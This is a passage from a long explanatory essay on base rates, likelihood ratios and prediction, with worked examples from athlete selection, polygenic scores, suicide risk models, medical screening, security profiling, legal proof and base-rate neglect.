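Within the squad, the scout recommended 9 of the 12 future professionals (75%) and 60 of the 388 others (15.5%). For someone already in the squad, a recommendation therefore has a ratio of 4.8, not 15. Multiplying the squad's odds of 12 to 388 by 4.8 gives the 13% in the table. Someone who multiplied the base-rate odds by 15 twice would get about 32%. This overestimate comes mostly from the 60 players whom both the coaches and the scout picked wrongly, when independent mistakes would have produced only about 15 such players.

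This method soon runs out of people. A third trait's ratio would depend on just 9 professionals, and a fourth's on even fewer. *Logistic regression* avoids splitting the data so finely by assuming that each trait multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever other traits a person has:

log-odds of the outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × squad + *b*₂ × recommendation.

Each trait is 1 if the player has it and 0 if not. The computer finds the three numbers that make the observed outcomes most probable. For these players, the odds with neither trait are about 1 to 1,840, and each trait multiplies them by 16.7. With both traits, the odds are 16.7 × 16.7 / 1,840, or about 0.15 to 1, which is again a probability of 13%.

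A squad place has an odds ratio of 37 by itself but 16.7 in the regression, because squad members are also more likely to have a recommendation and the regression counts the overlap between the two only once. Published odds ratios "adjusted for" other factors have been corrected in this way. An adjusted ratio applies only when used together with those factors, so 37 is the right figure for someone who knows only that a player was in the squad.

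### Traits that matter only in company

The regression above would be wrong if one trait's effect depended on another trait, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Suppose 10% of a million people have trait A, 10% have trait B, and the traits are unrelated. The chance of the outcome is 1 in 100 for people with both traits and 1 in 10,000 for everyone else.

| | People | Reach the outcome | Actual chance | Chance from a regression without an interaction |
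|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| A only | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.055% |
| B only | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.055% |
| Neither | 810,000 | 81 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A researcher who studied A without measuring B would find that people with A are 11 times as likely to have the outcome, even though A makes no difference to the 90% who lack B and multiplies the chance by 100 for the 10% who have it. A regression that includes both traits but no interaction overestimates the chances of people with only one trait more than fivefold, and underestimates the chances of people with both.

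The remedy is to add a term that equals 1 only for people with both traits. It is hard to know which terms to add, because 100 traits form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Machine-learning methods based on decision trees can find interactions that nobody specified in advance, but they need data on many people who had the outcome. Otherwise, they will pick out coincidences as well as real interactions.

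### Polygenic scores

Genetics has an unusually large number of weak predictors. A *polygenic score* for a disease is a weighted sum of the variants in a person's DNA that are associated with the disease, and can include from a few hundred to a few million of them. Researchers usually take the weights from the logarithms of odds ratios, so the score works much like a sum of weights of evidence. To avoid double counting, they drop or down-weight variants that are highly correlated with the most strongly associated variant nearby.

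*Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 926 scores for 310 diseases from a public catalogue. The team converted the catalogue's performance measures, such as odds ratios, into sensitivities at a false positive rate of 5%. The median sensitivity was 11%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Scores for coronary artery disease did slightly better, with a median of 12% and a ratio of 2.4. At age 50, the odds of developing the disease within ten years are about 1:19, and a positive result raises them to about 1:8. For breast cancer, a positive result raises the odds from 1:41 to 1:21.

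*Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) attributes the weakness to the small difference between the two groups' scores. People who later develop a disease typically average only 0.4 SDs higher than people who don't, whereas a sensitivity of 80% at the same false positive rate would require a gap of 2.5 SDs. If both groups' scores are normal with the same SD and their means are *d* SDs apart, the average weight of evidence for someone who will get the disease is about 2.2 × *d*² decibans. A gap of 0.4 SDs gives about 0.35 decibans, roughly as much as one throw of Good's die, and a gap of 2.5 SDs gives almost 14. Since independent weights add, it would take about 39 independent scores of typical strength to match a test with a 2.5 SD gap.

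More data has helped only a little. A coronary score from 2023 drew on over 269,000 patients and more than a million other people, and included variants linked to risk factors such as blood pressure. Hingorani calculates that its sensitivity was 14%, compared with 11% for the same group's 2018 score, and calls the improvement trivial. The average weight of evidence nearly doubled on Good's scale, but only from 0.35 to 0.65 decibans. People in the top 5% on the newer score have three times the risk of everyone else, whereas a single mutation that causes very high cholesterol raises the risk of coronary disease up to age 50 about fifteenfold.

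Results from a different group of patients are similar. *Utility of polygenic scores across diverse diseases in a hospital cohort* covered 457 traits at China Medical University Hospital, and the scores for only 49 of them had an AUC above 0.6. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hingorani's typical score has an AUC of 0.62.

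Hingorani and colleagues reanalysed a study that combined polygenic scores with ordinary risk factors for heart disease and stroke, as supporters of the scores say doctors should. The ordinary factors alone detected 60% of future cases with a false positive rate of 24%, and adding the scores changed these figures to 61% and 23%. The gain was small mainly because the scores are weak predictors, rather than because they overlap with the ordinary factors. In the normal model, even a completely independent score with a gap of 0.4 would have raised the sensitivity only to about 62%.

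### Predicting suicide from health records

Health records contain many possible predictors of suicide, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital visits and earlier self-harm. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had good overall accuracy, but in most of them no more than 1% of the people flagged died by suicide. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, for example, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths, but only 0.26% of the high-scoring patients died by suicide within 90 days.

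Newer machine-learning models have about the same strength. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. For suicide, the sensitivity was 45% and the likelihood ratio 9.9, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 21.9. The ratios for self-harm and for the two outcomes combined were between 6.5 and 9.4. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. The team also calculated what a ratio of 10 would mean in different populations:

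| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Chance after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 17% |
| Self-harm again after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

In the general population, where the base rate is 1 in 10,000, a model therefore predicts about as well as one trait with a ratio of 10. A likely reason is that the predictors overlap. A diagnosis of severe depression, a prescription for it and a hospital stay because of it are three entries in the record but largely reflect one fact about the patient. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared a simple model with random forests, neural networks and a combination of methods that used more detail about when events happened, and found that the added complexity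 did not improve prediction.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found a similar pattern. Models with more candidate predictors than recorded outcomes had a median C index (here equivalent to the AUC) of 0.82, and so did models with fewer. The data often included too few outcomes to support complex models. Half of the models were developed using data on no more than 137 people with the outcome, while the median number of candidate predictor terms was 150.

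Seyedsalehi and colleagues are more optimistic than Spittal and colleagues, who consider the models too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a median C index of 0.81 when researchers tested models on new data, which is comparable to models in other areas of medicine, and they conclude that pessimism about predicting suicide is not based on evidence. The two teams disagree less about accuracy than their conclusions suggest. If scores are normally distributed, a C index of 0.81 means a sensitivity of about 34% at a false positive rate of 5%, or a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is within Spittal's range. The teams still disagree about whether a ratio of 7 to 10 is useful at such low base rates, and that depends on what a doctor would do with the result.

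A small model can work well in a new population if its users correct the base rate. OxSATS estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm from 11 routine facts about a patient, using weights from Swedish registers. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 16,130 people treated for self-harm in Oxford, of whom 106 (0.7%) died by suicide within a year. OxSATS ranked patients by risk nearly as well as in Sweden, with a C index of 0.73 against 0.77, even though one of the 11 predictors was unavailable. But the number of suicides was only 57% of what the model predicted, mainly because suicide was less common in the Oxford group.

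The team then reset the starting odds and rescaled all the weights by a common factor, which made the predicted and observed totals match. Because they checked this match on the same data they used to make the correction, the corrected model still needs a test on other patients. Spittal's table assumes a base rate of 2% for this group. At the Oxford rate of 0.7%, a likelihood ratio of 10 would give a probability of under 7% instead of 17%.

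Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues (2026) do report a large gain from complex methods in *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients*, which used records of 32,661 mental health patients at a hospital in Catalonia. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.84, while gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reached 0.96. At the reported cut-offs, the likelihood ratios were about 4 and 15. Interactions between predictors could explain the difference, but the test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. The predictors and outcomes also came from the same six and a half years of records, so some predictors, such as psychiatric medicines, could be results of a suicide attempt. Of the outcomes, 94% were attempts rather than deaths, which made the base rate 8.5%.

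New kinds of information may help more than new ways of combining old records. Matthew Nock's team at Harvard surveyed high-risk adults and adolescents in real time by smartphone and predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they occurred, according to Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026). Old diagnoses don't show a patient's state this week, so the surveys could improve predictions based on them. How much they would help depends on the false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 75%, the likelihood ratio would be 15 if the surveys also flagged 5% of the weeks without an attempt, but only 3 if they flagged 25%.

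## Deciding what to do when most people with the trait will not reach the outcome

According to the reconstructed championship data, an international junior has an 18% chance of becoming a senior international. A selector has to turn that chance into a yes-or-no decision, and for rare outcomes the most accurate rule is often useless. Swets, Dawes and Monahan distinguish methods that make such decisions more accurate from methods that improve their utility, which find more true cases without an unreasonable number of false alarms.

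### Beating a prediction of "no" for everyone

A forecaster who predicts that none of the 100,000 athletes in the reconstruction will become a senior international is right 99.4% of the time. Another forecaster predicts success for the 946 international juniors and failure for everyone else. This corrects 170 of the first forecaster's errors but adds 776 new ones, so accuracy falls to 98.8%, even though junior success multiplies the odds of senior success by 36.

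Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, gave psychologists the condition for avoiding this. Predicting "yes" for people with a trait improves accuracy only if more than half of them reach the outcome, which means that their odds exceed 1. Those odds are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, so a trait beats a constant prediction of "no" only if

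base-rate odds × likelihood ratio > 1.

For the international juniors, the product is about 0.22. If 1 person in 10,000 reaches an outcome, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 9,999 for most people with the trait to reach it.

Vrieze calls predicting the same outcome for everyone "betting the base rate" and compares it with the F scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Psychologists treat a high F score as a sign that someone is exaggerating their symptoms.

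| Base rate | Cut-off score | Odds × likelihood ratio | Correct using the test | Correct betting the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 2.6 | 82% | 55% |
| 45% | 100 | 4.0 | 88% | 55% |
| 16% | 90 | 0.6 | 74% | 84% |
| 16% | 100 | 1.0 | 84% | 84% |

In the third row the test has a sensitivity of 100%, but a psychologist who ignored it would still make fewer mistakes. In the last row the product is almost exactly 1, and the two methods tie.

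Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. Roush shows the problem in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* with an example adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. One in 1,000 of a factory's protective masks is defective, and a detector gives the wrong answer for 3 masks in 1,000. Out of a million masks, an inspector who passes everything makes 1,000 mistakes, while one who uses the detector makes about 3,000. The detector is not worth using by Meehl and Rosen's condition, since the product is only 0.33. But most hospitals would prefer the second inspector, who throws away 2,997 good masks but sends them only 3 defective ones, while the first sends them 1,000.

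### The action threshold

Let *C* be the cost of acting on a person who would not reach the outcome, and *B* the benefit of acting on one who would. If the probability of the outcome is *p*, acting brings an average gain of *pB* and an average loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

In terms of odds, the condition is base-rate odds × likelihood ratio > *C*/*B*. Meehl and Rosen's condition is the special case in which *C* and *B* are equal. A quarter of the masks that the detector flags are defective, so throwing flagged masks away makes sense if stopping a defective one is worth more than about three good ones.

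At an 18% chance, acting is worthwhile if *B* is more than about 4.6 times *C*, because 82/18 is about 4.6. An athlete who was not an international junior has a 0.44% chance, so *B* would have to be more than about 225 times *C*. If *B* is 50 times *C*, a selector should therefore accept the international juniors and turn the others away. The selector should accept nobody if the ratio is 2 and everybody if it is 500. Junior success changes the decision only when the ratio is between about 4.6 and 225. Because this range is wide, the trait can be very useful even though it lowers the accuracy of a yes-or-no forecast.

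In Vrieze's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 15 units of annoyance, and having one in the rain prevents 47. The threshold for taking it is a 15/(15 + 47), or 24%, chance of rain. A 30% chance therefore justifies taking the umbrella, even though it probably won't rain.

Vrieze's clinical example is patients who have a plan for suicide but deny any intention of carrying it out, with a base rate of about 1%. If an unnecessary hospital stay costs 100 units and preventing a suicide is worth 225, the threshold for admission is 31%, and the doctor should not admit them. If the figures are 1 and 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, and the doctor should. Vrieze made up both sets of figures, and he asks whose costs should count, how anyone could measure them, and whether that difficulty is a reason to ignore the question. Doctors can't avoid the question, because admitting or discharging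 a patient means taking a position on the ratio between the two values.

The threshold also helps clarify the disagreement about suicide prediction models. For patients treated for self-harm in Oxford, a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a probability of suicide of under 7%. Acting on that probability is worthwhile if *B* is more than about 14 times *C*. A follow-up phone call could easily meet this condition, while compulsory admission might not, so the same model may be good enough to justify the call but much too weak to justify admission.

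*B* should include only the benefit that acting adds. If a drug prevents half of heart attacks, a doctor can count only half the value of avoiding a heart attack. Likewise, an athlete who would reach the senior team without help gains little from a training place, so a trait that predicts who will reach the team may not predict who would benefit most from training.

A shortage of places also changes the rule. If 300 candidates are above the threshold but there are only 100 places, selectors should take the 100 with the highest probabilities, assuming *B* and *C* are the same for everyone. The threshold then matters only for deciding whether to leave a place empty.

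### Why a strong risk factor can be a poor screening test

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms to find those who need further attention. A trait that greatly raises the risk of a disease often performs badly as a screening test. Khoury, Newill and Chase worked out how performance depends on the frequency of the trait, the frequency of the disease and the risk ratio in *Epidemiologic evaluation of screening for risk factors* (1985).

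Let *g* be the share of people with the trait, *D* the share with the disease and *R* the risk ratio. If people without the trait have a risk of *q*, people with it have a risk of *Rq*, and the average over both groups must be *D*:

*D* = *gRq* + (1 − *g*)*q*.

Solving for *q* gives *D* / [1 + *g*(*R* − 1)], and therefore

positive predictive value = *RD* / [1 + *g*(*R* − 1)],

sensitivity = *gR* / [1 + *g*(*R* − 1)].

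For a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a trait that multiplies the risk by 100, the results are:

| Share of people with the trait | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 92% |

A risk ratio of 100 is very large by medical standards, yet no row in the table has both high sensitivity and high predictive value. The base rates keep sensitivity low when the trait is rarer than the disease, and predictive value low when the trait is more common, as with HLA-B27 (5.6%).

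The two measures can both be high only if the trait and the disease are about equally common. Khoury and colleagues found that, even then, rare diseases require risk ratios above 100. When the frequencies are equal, both measures reach 50% at a risk ratio *R* of (1 − *D*)/*D*, where *D* is the proportion of people with the disease. This ratio is 99 for a disease affecting 1% of people and 999 for one affecting 0.1%.

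A screening programme may therefore accept a weak risk factor for a common condition and reject a strong one for a rare condition. *Positive predictive value highlights four novel candidates for actionable genetic screening* set a minimum predictive value of 30%, which seven genes met in both groups studied. Variants in one of these genes, *MIP*, met it with an odds ratio of only 4.6 because the condition they predict, cataracts, is common. HLA-B27 carriers have about 100 times other people's risk of ankylosing spondylitis, but the predictive value of HLA-B27 would be far below 30% because the disease is rare.

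For measurements that come in degrees, such as cholesterol, researchers often report how much more common the disease is in the top fifth of the population than in the bottom fifth. Nicholas Wald, Allan Hackshaw and Chris Frost argued in 1999 that even a large ratio of this kind usually means a poor test. The comparison sets one extreme against the other and leaves out the middle 60% of people, where many of the cases occur. If the scores of people with and without a rare disease are normal with the same SD, the figures are:

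| Gap between the two means, in SDs | Odds ratio, top fifth against bottom fifth | Sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 11% |
| 1.0 | 17 | 26% |
| 1.5 | 78 | 44% |
| 2.0 | 390 | 64% |
| 2.5 | 2,300 | 80% |

A measurement would need an odds ratio of about 120 to detect half of the cases. Wald later helped put a converter online that turns an odds ratio into a sensitivity and a false positive rate, so doctors can use it to check a new risk factor.

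### Testing in two stages

The low predictive value of a first test matters less if a positive result leads only to a second test. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* recommends this two-step approach for finding type 1 diabetes before symptoms appear. Early type 1 diabetes leaves time to repeat the test, and the added certainty justifies the delay, whereas doctors facing a severe, highly contagious disease may have to act at once and accept many false positives.

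In an invented example, 300 of 100,000 children have the early disease, and two tests each have 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate. The tests' errors are independent.

| | Children tested | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 100,000 | 270 | 1,994 | 12% |
| Second test | 2,264 | 243 | 40 | 86% |

The second test raises the predictive value from 12% to 86%, and only 2,264 children have to take it. But the programme now misses 57 of the 300 cases instead of 30. The predictive value rises this much only if the two tests' errors are independent. If half of the children with a false positive on the first test had another on the second, there would be 997 false positives instead of 40, and the predictive value would be only 20%.

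Each stage has its own threshold for action. A woman with a positive result in the earlier breast screening example has about a 4% chance of cancer, which is far too low to justify surgery. Matthews (2025) argues that the screening is still useful because a positive result raises the odds of cancer 8.5-fold. A further examination is worthwhile if the benefit of finding a cancer is more than about 23 times the burden of examining a healthy woman. A junior championship can likewise serve as a first stage, after which every international junior gets a trial week and those who do well in it get a full training place.

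### When most cases come from people at ordinary risk

Two-stage testing can remove false positives, but it can't recover people the first stage missed. In the 1980s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at a small risk can produce more cases than a few people at a high risk. *Combining rare and common genetic variants improves population risk stratification* provides figures for breast cancer. Under one of its screening strategies, 1,998 women had a high genetic risk, and an estimated 34% of them would be diagnosed by age 70, compared with 7.6% of the other 23,593 women. That makes about 679 cases in the high-risk group and 1,793 among the other women, so 73% of the cases would occur outside the high-risk group.

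The choice of whom to help therefore depends on how expensive or burdensome the help is. Halving the risk of the high-risk women would prevent about 340 cases and lower each woman's risk by 17 percentage points. Cutting every woman's risk by 14% would prevent the same number of cases, but the measure would have to reach 25,591 women and would lower the average woman's risk by only 1.3 points. Rose called this the *prevention paradox*: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part.

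For the same reason, the best target for prevention can be a very poor predictor. *Quantification of population benefit in evaluation of biomarkers* compares sensitivity with the *population attributable risk*, the share of cases that would not have occurred if a causal risk factor had been absent. In the notation above, this share is

*g*(*R* − 1) / [1 + *g*(*R* − 1)].

If half of the population has a trait that doubles the risk, the trait accounts for 33% of cases. If 1 person in 1,000 has a trait that multiplies the risk by 100, that trait accounts for 9%. Knowing that someone has the common trait raises their estimated risk by only a third above the base rate, but removing that trait from the population would prevent over three times as many cases as removing the rare one.

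A practical compromise for preventing heart disease and stroke is to treat everyone above a certain age. Wald, Simmonds and Morris (2011), in *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone*, simulated 500,000 people with the ages and risk factors of the population of England and Wales. They compared an age cut-off with a risk assessment every five years that also used blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes.

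| Who receives preventive treatment | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Cost per year of life gained without heart disease or stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 55 or over | 86% | 24% | £2,000 |
| Everyone with a ten-year risk of at least 8% | 86% | 21% | £2,200 |
| Everyone aged 66 or over | 66% | 12% | £1,800 |
| Everyone with a ten-year risk of at least 20% | 66% | 9% | £2,200 |

The full assessment gives fewer false positives at the same sensitivity, but the assessments cost more than the treatment they avoid. This assumes £150 per assessment and £200 per year of treatment, and leaves out the inconvenience of taking pills. The false positive rates are also lower because the model includes children and young adults, whom both methods correctly leave untreated. Among people aged 40 to 89, the rates are about twice as high.

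The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of method. A 20% risk threshold makes sense if the benefit of treating someone who would fall ill is four times the harm of treating someone who wouldn't. An 8% threshold implies that the benefit is 11.5 times the harm. The 20% threshold, which was widely used, would miss 52% of the heart attacks and strokes that people have in their fifties, but only 5% of those that people have after 70.

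Restricting a programme to a high-risk group makes most sense when the programme does harm. *Polygenic risk scores to stratify cancer screening should predict mortality not incidence* concludes that if screening is cheap and harmless, it is better to screen everyone and find nearly all the cancers. As the harms grow, selecting by risk becomes more attractive, provided the score is accurate. The choice is more complicated for cancers that screening often *overdiagnoses*, finding tumours that would never have caused trouble. A score that predicts who will have a tumour, but not who will die of one, concentrates screening on people who may have harmless tumours, so using it to restrict screening removes more of the benefit than of the harm.

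### Searching for one person

Sometimes searchers want to find one person in a large population, such as a murderer in a town, and know that some people are likelier than others to be the one. Press showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009) that if they choose whom to check at random and can check the same person repeatedly, making each person's chance of being checked proportional to their risk takes as many checks on average as ignoring risk.

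Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that person *i* is the target, and *q*ᵢ the probability that any given check falls on person *i*. If person *i* is the target, the search takes 1/*q*ᵢ checks on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. Averaging over everyone who might be the target gives

average number of checks = Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ.

With *N* people and uniform checking, every *q*ᵢ is 1/*N* and the average is *N*. With checking in proportion to risk, *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, so each term is 1 and the average is again *N*. The lowest possible average is (Σ√*p*ᵢ)², which requires making *q*ᵢ proportional to the *square root* of *p*ᵢ. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, give a short proof. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

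(Σ√*p*ᵢ)² = (Σ √(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) × √*q*ᵢ)² ≤ (Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) × (Σ *q*ᵢ).

The last sum is 1, so no choice of *q*ᵢ can bring the average below (Σ√*p*ᵢ)². Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of someone with nine times the average traveller's risk, who would face three times as many checks under this rule.

Suppose 10 people in a population of 1,000 each have 100 times the risk of each of the other 990. If one person reaches the outcome, there is about a 50% chance that the person is one of the ten.

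| How searchers choose whom to check | Share of checks on the ten | Average checks if the target is one of the ten | Average checks if not | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 20 | 1,990 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 9% | 109 | 1,090 | 597 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk finds a high-risk target very quickly. But when the target is someone else, half of all checks go repeatedly to the same ten innocent people. The square-root rule takes somewhat longer to find a high-risk target, but it saves far more time when the target is someone else.

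The result assumes that there is exactly one target, that the probabilities are correct, and that the search continues until it succeeds. It also assumes that a check always detects the target and that the searchers keep no record of whom they have cleared. If a check detects person *i* only with probability *s*ᵢ, the best *q*ᵢ is proportional to √(*p*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ), so people who are harder to detect should be checked more often.

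Searchers who can list everyone and record whom they have checked should instead work down from the highest risk, checking each person once. In the example this takes 254 checks on average, compared with about 500 for going through the list in random order. Press called random checking the democratic strategy and checking in order of risk the authoritarian one, because a government would need great control over its citizens to carry it out.

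Press had airport security in mind, where the assumption of an unlimited search is hard to defend. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that a terrorist who carries a bomb onto a plane will not come back to be checked again. The aim should be to minimise the chance that he gets through the first time, and the best way is to check the people with the highest risk. In Meng's example, one of 880 passengers is a terrorist and staff can check 220. The terrorist escapes 75% of the time under uniform checking, 34% under the square-root rule and 15% if staff check the 220 riskiest passengers. In the population of 1,000, ten checks would find the target 1% of the time under uniform checking, 5% under the square-root rule and 50% if they all went to the ten high-risk people.

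Meng also found a mistake in Press's later article on airports, where the formula could give some passengers a probability of selection greater than 1. Hoogstrate and Klaassen agree, and add that Press formulated his models too loosely for readers to judge their practical relevance easily. Their own analysis also sets no limit on the number of checks, and it is meant for a closed population that is certain to contain one target. An airport meets neither of these two conditions, and nobody has exact probabilities for its passengers. Meng notes that terrorists may adapt to any rule that doesn't treat everyone alike, so he doesn't regard his own calculation as a case for strong profiling.

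### Whether group statistics can justify a verdict

A criminal court also risks two errors, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* treats this as a statement about how bad each error is relative to the other. If the first is ten times as bad as the second, *C* is ten times *B*, and a court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

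Roush describes a case that tests this reasoning. During a riot, 25 people each carry a television out of a shop. The owner has a receipt showing that one of them paid in cash, but can't remember the customer's face. Each of the 25 is therefore 96% likely to be a thief, which is above the threshold, so the court should apparently convict all of them, including the customer. Most people think it should convict none on this evidence alone. American courts seem to agree, even in civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower. Roush cites *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), among others.

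Some philosophers, including Juan Comesaña and David Papineau, think this reluctance is excessive or misplaced, and they have a good argument. Convicting all 25 people would produce one wrongful conviction and 24 correct ones. Relying on eyewitnesses whose testimony made guilt 95% probable would produce one wrongful conviction for every 19 correct ones, yet many people who reject the statistic would accept the witness. If courts follow this preference, a larger share of the people they convict will be innocent. The witness's reliability is also a statistic, since it comes from how often people in similar conditions identify the right person.

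Those who defend the reluctance usually say that a verdict needs more than a high probability. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that the evidence must have a suitable causal connection to the crime. Others require that the court *know* the defendant is guilty, or that it would not have believed the defendant guilty if he were innocent. The statistic about the televisions fails this last test because it would be the same for the customer as for a thief.

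Roush argues that probability theory can express the objection without any such addition. Among the 25 people, the statistic points to guilt for 100% of the thieves and 100% of the innocent, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A witness who picks out 95% of guilty suspects and 5% of innocent ones has a ratio of 19. The 96% comes entirely from the base rate, and a court that relied on it would be certain to convict any innocent person in the group. Her argument draws support from the legal scholar Edward Cheng's view that criminal courts must keep the risk of a false conviction acceptably low as well as maximise utility. Convicting on the base rate would also give people in the group no reason to obey the law, because they would be punished either way.

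But the ratio of 1 depends on the reference class. In a town of 10,000, almost no innocent resident carried a television out of the shop that day, so having done so is very strong evidence of theft. It narrows the suspects from 10,000 to 25 but doesn't help distinguish among them. Defenders of statistical evidence can fairly reply that this narrowing removes most of the uncertainty. But a trial has to settle whether this defendant is the exception, and the court has heard no evidence on that question.

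A search requires less evidence than a verdict, and statistics can protect innocent people from unnecessary searches. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* found that police officers deciding whom to frisk for weapons responded only slightly to risk, and frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If they had frisked only people who were likely to be carrying a weapon, they could have found almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, including far fewer members of minorities. Courts have mostly not decided whether the police must use the more efficient method.

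## Explaining the result so that others read it correctly

Readers can misunderstand a result even when every calculation is correct. Some people who hear that international juniors are 41 times as likely as other athletes to reach senior championships will assume that most international juniors do. Most of the experiments concern this mistake. Others will hear that 82% of the juniors never reach senior championships, or that 72% of senior internationals had no junior record, and conclude that junior success doesn't predict senior success. This second mistake also appears in specialist work, including the 2023 meta-analysis of athletes.

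### Base-rate neglect

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, wrote a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who was intelligent and orderly, fond of corny puns and not very interested in other people. Sixty-five volunteers ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each. Another 114 people, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying each one. A third group of 69 people estimated the share of all first-year graduate students in each field.

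The likelihood rankings were almost identical to the similarity rankings (a correlation of 0.97) and correlated negatively with the estimated base rates (−0.65). More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the estimated shares were 7% for computer science and 20% for humanities and education.

That answer could be right if the sketch fitted computer science students more than about three times as often as humanities and education students, because it would then outweigh the base rates. But the psychology students did not believe the sketch was such good evidence. It supposedly came from projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material, and the students estimated that predictions from such tests would name the right field only 23% of the time. Always guessing humanities and education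 would have been right about 20% of the time.

A second experiment told participants the base rates. One group of 85 people read that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group of 86 read that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. A description has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, so the second group's odds should be higher by the ratio of the base-rate odds, (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44. If the first group put a man at 50%, the second should have put him at 84%. The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%.

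One of the five men, Dick, was able, motivated and well liked, which fits engineers and lawyers equally well. The correct answers for him were therefore 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer in both was 50%. When the same people judged a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. They understood the base rate but ignored it once they had any information about the individual, even if it was worthless.

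### When people do use base rates

Even in 1973, participants gave the base rate some weight, since the gap between 50% and 55% was statistically significant. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave a version of the problem to 2,058 American adults, along with ten other classic experiments that compare groups. They replicated the other ten results but not this one, because people's answers depended on the base rate, both the first time and when they repeated the task weeks later. A sample that large can detect a shift of a few points, so people may still give base rates much less weight than Bayes' theorem requires.

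Kahneman and Tversky expected base rates to matter more in some problems than in others. People have a mental picture of an engineer, but not of a student who wins a fellowship, so they can't judge a fellowship candidate by resemblance alone.

People also use a base rate more when it seems causally related to the case. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the taxi in a hit-and-run accident as blue. If 85% of the city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, the chance that the witness is right is 41%, but most people answer 80%. They give lower answers if they read instead that the city has equal numbers of green and blue taxis but green ones cause 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the second version suggests that the green drivers are reckless.

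Learning from experience helps as well. In several studies, people who saw cases one after another followed the base rates more closely than people who read a summary of them. But experience can also mislead. In a 1988 experiment by Medin and Edelson, volunteers learned to diagnose two invented diseases, one three times as common as the other. Each disease had its own telltale symptom, and when a new patient had both symptoms, the volunteers tended to choose the rarer disease.

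These results are evidence that people can use base rates. They are less reassuring for someone writing a report, because its readers see the base rate as a written statistic, which is the least effective way to present it.

### Mistaking "more common" for "common"

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer an explanation of why a strong association makes people overestimate a frequency. Many people think of the Irish as red-haired, but only about 10% are. Red hair is, however, much more common among the Irish than among other people. In the model, the features that come to mind first are those with the highest ratio

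P(feature given group) / P(feature given comparison group),

and people then give those features too much weight. With red hair as the trait and being Irish as the outcome, this is the likelihood ratio. People therefore answer a question about frequency with something that reflects a likelihood ratio.

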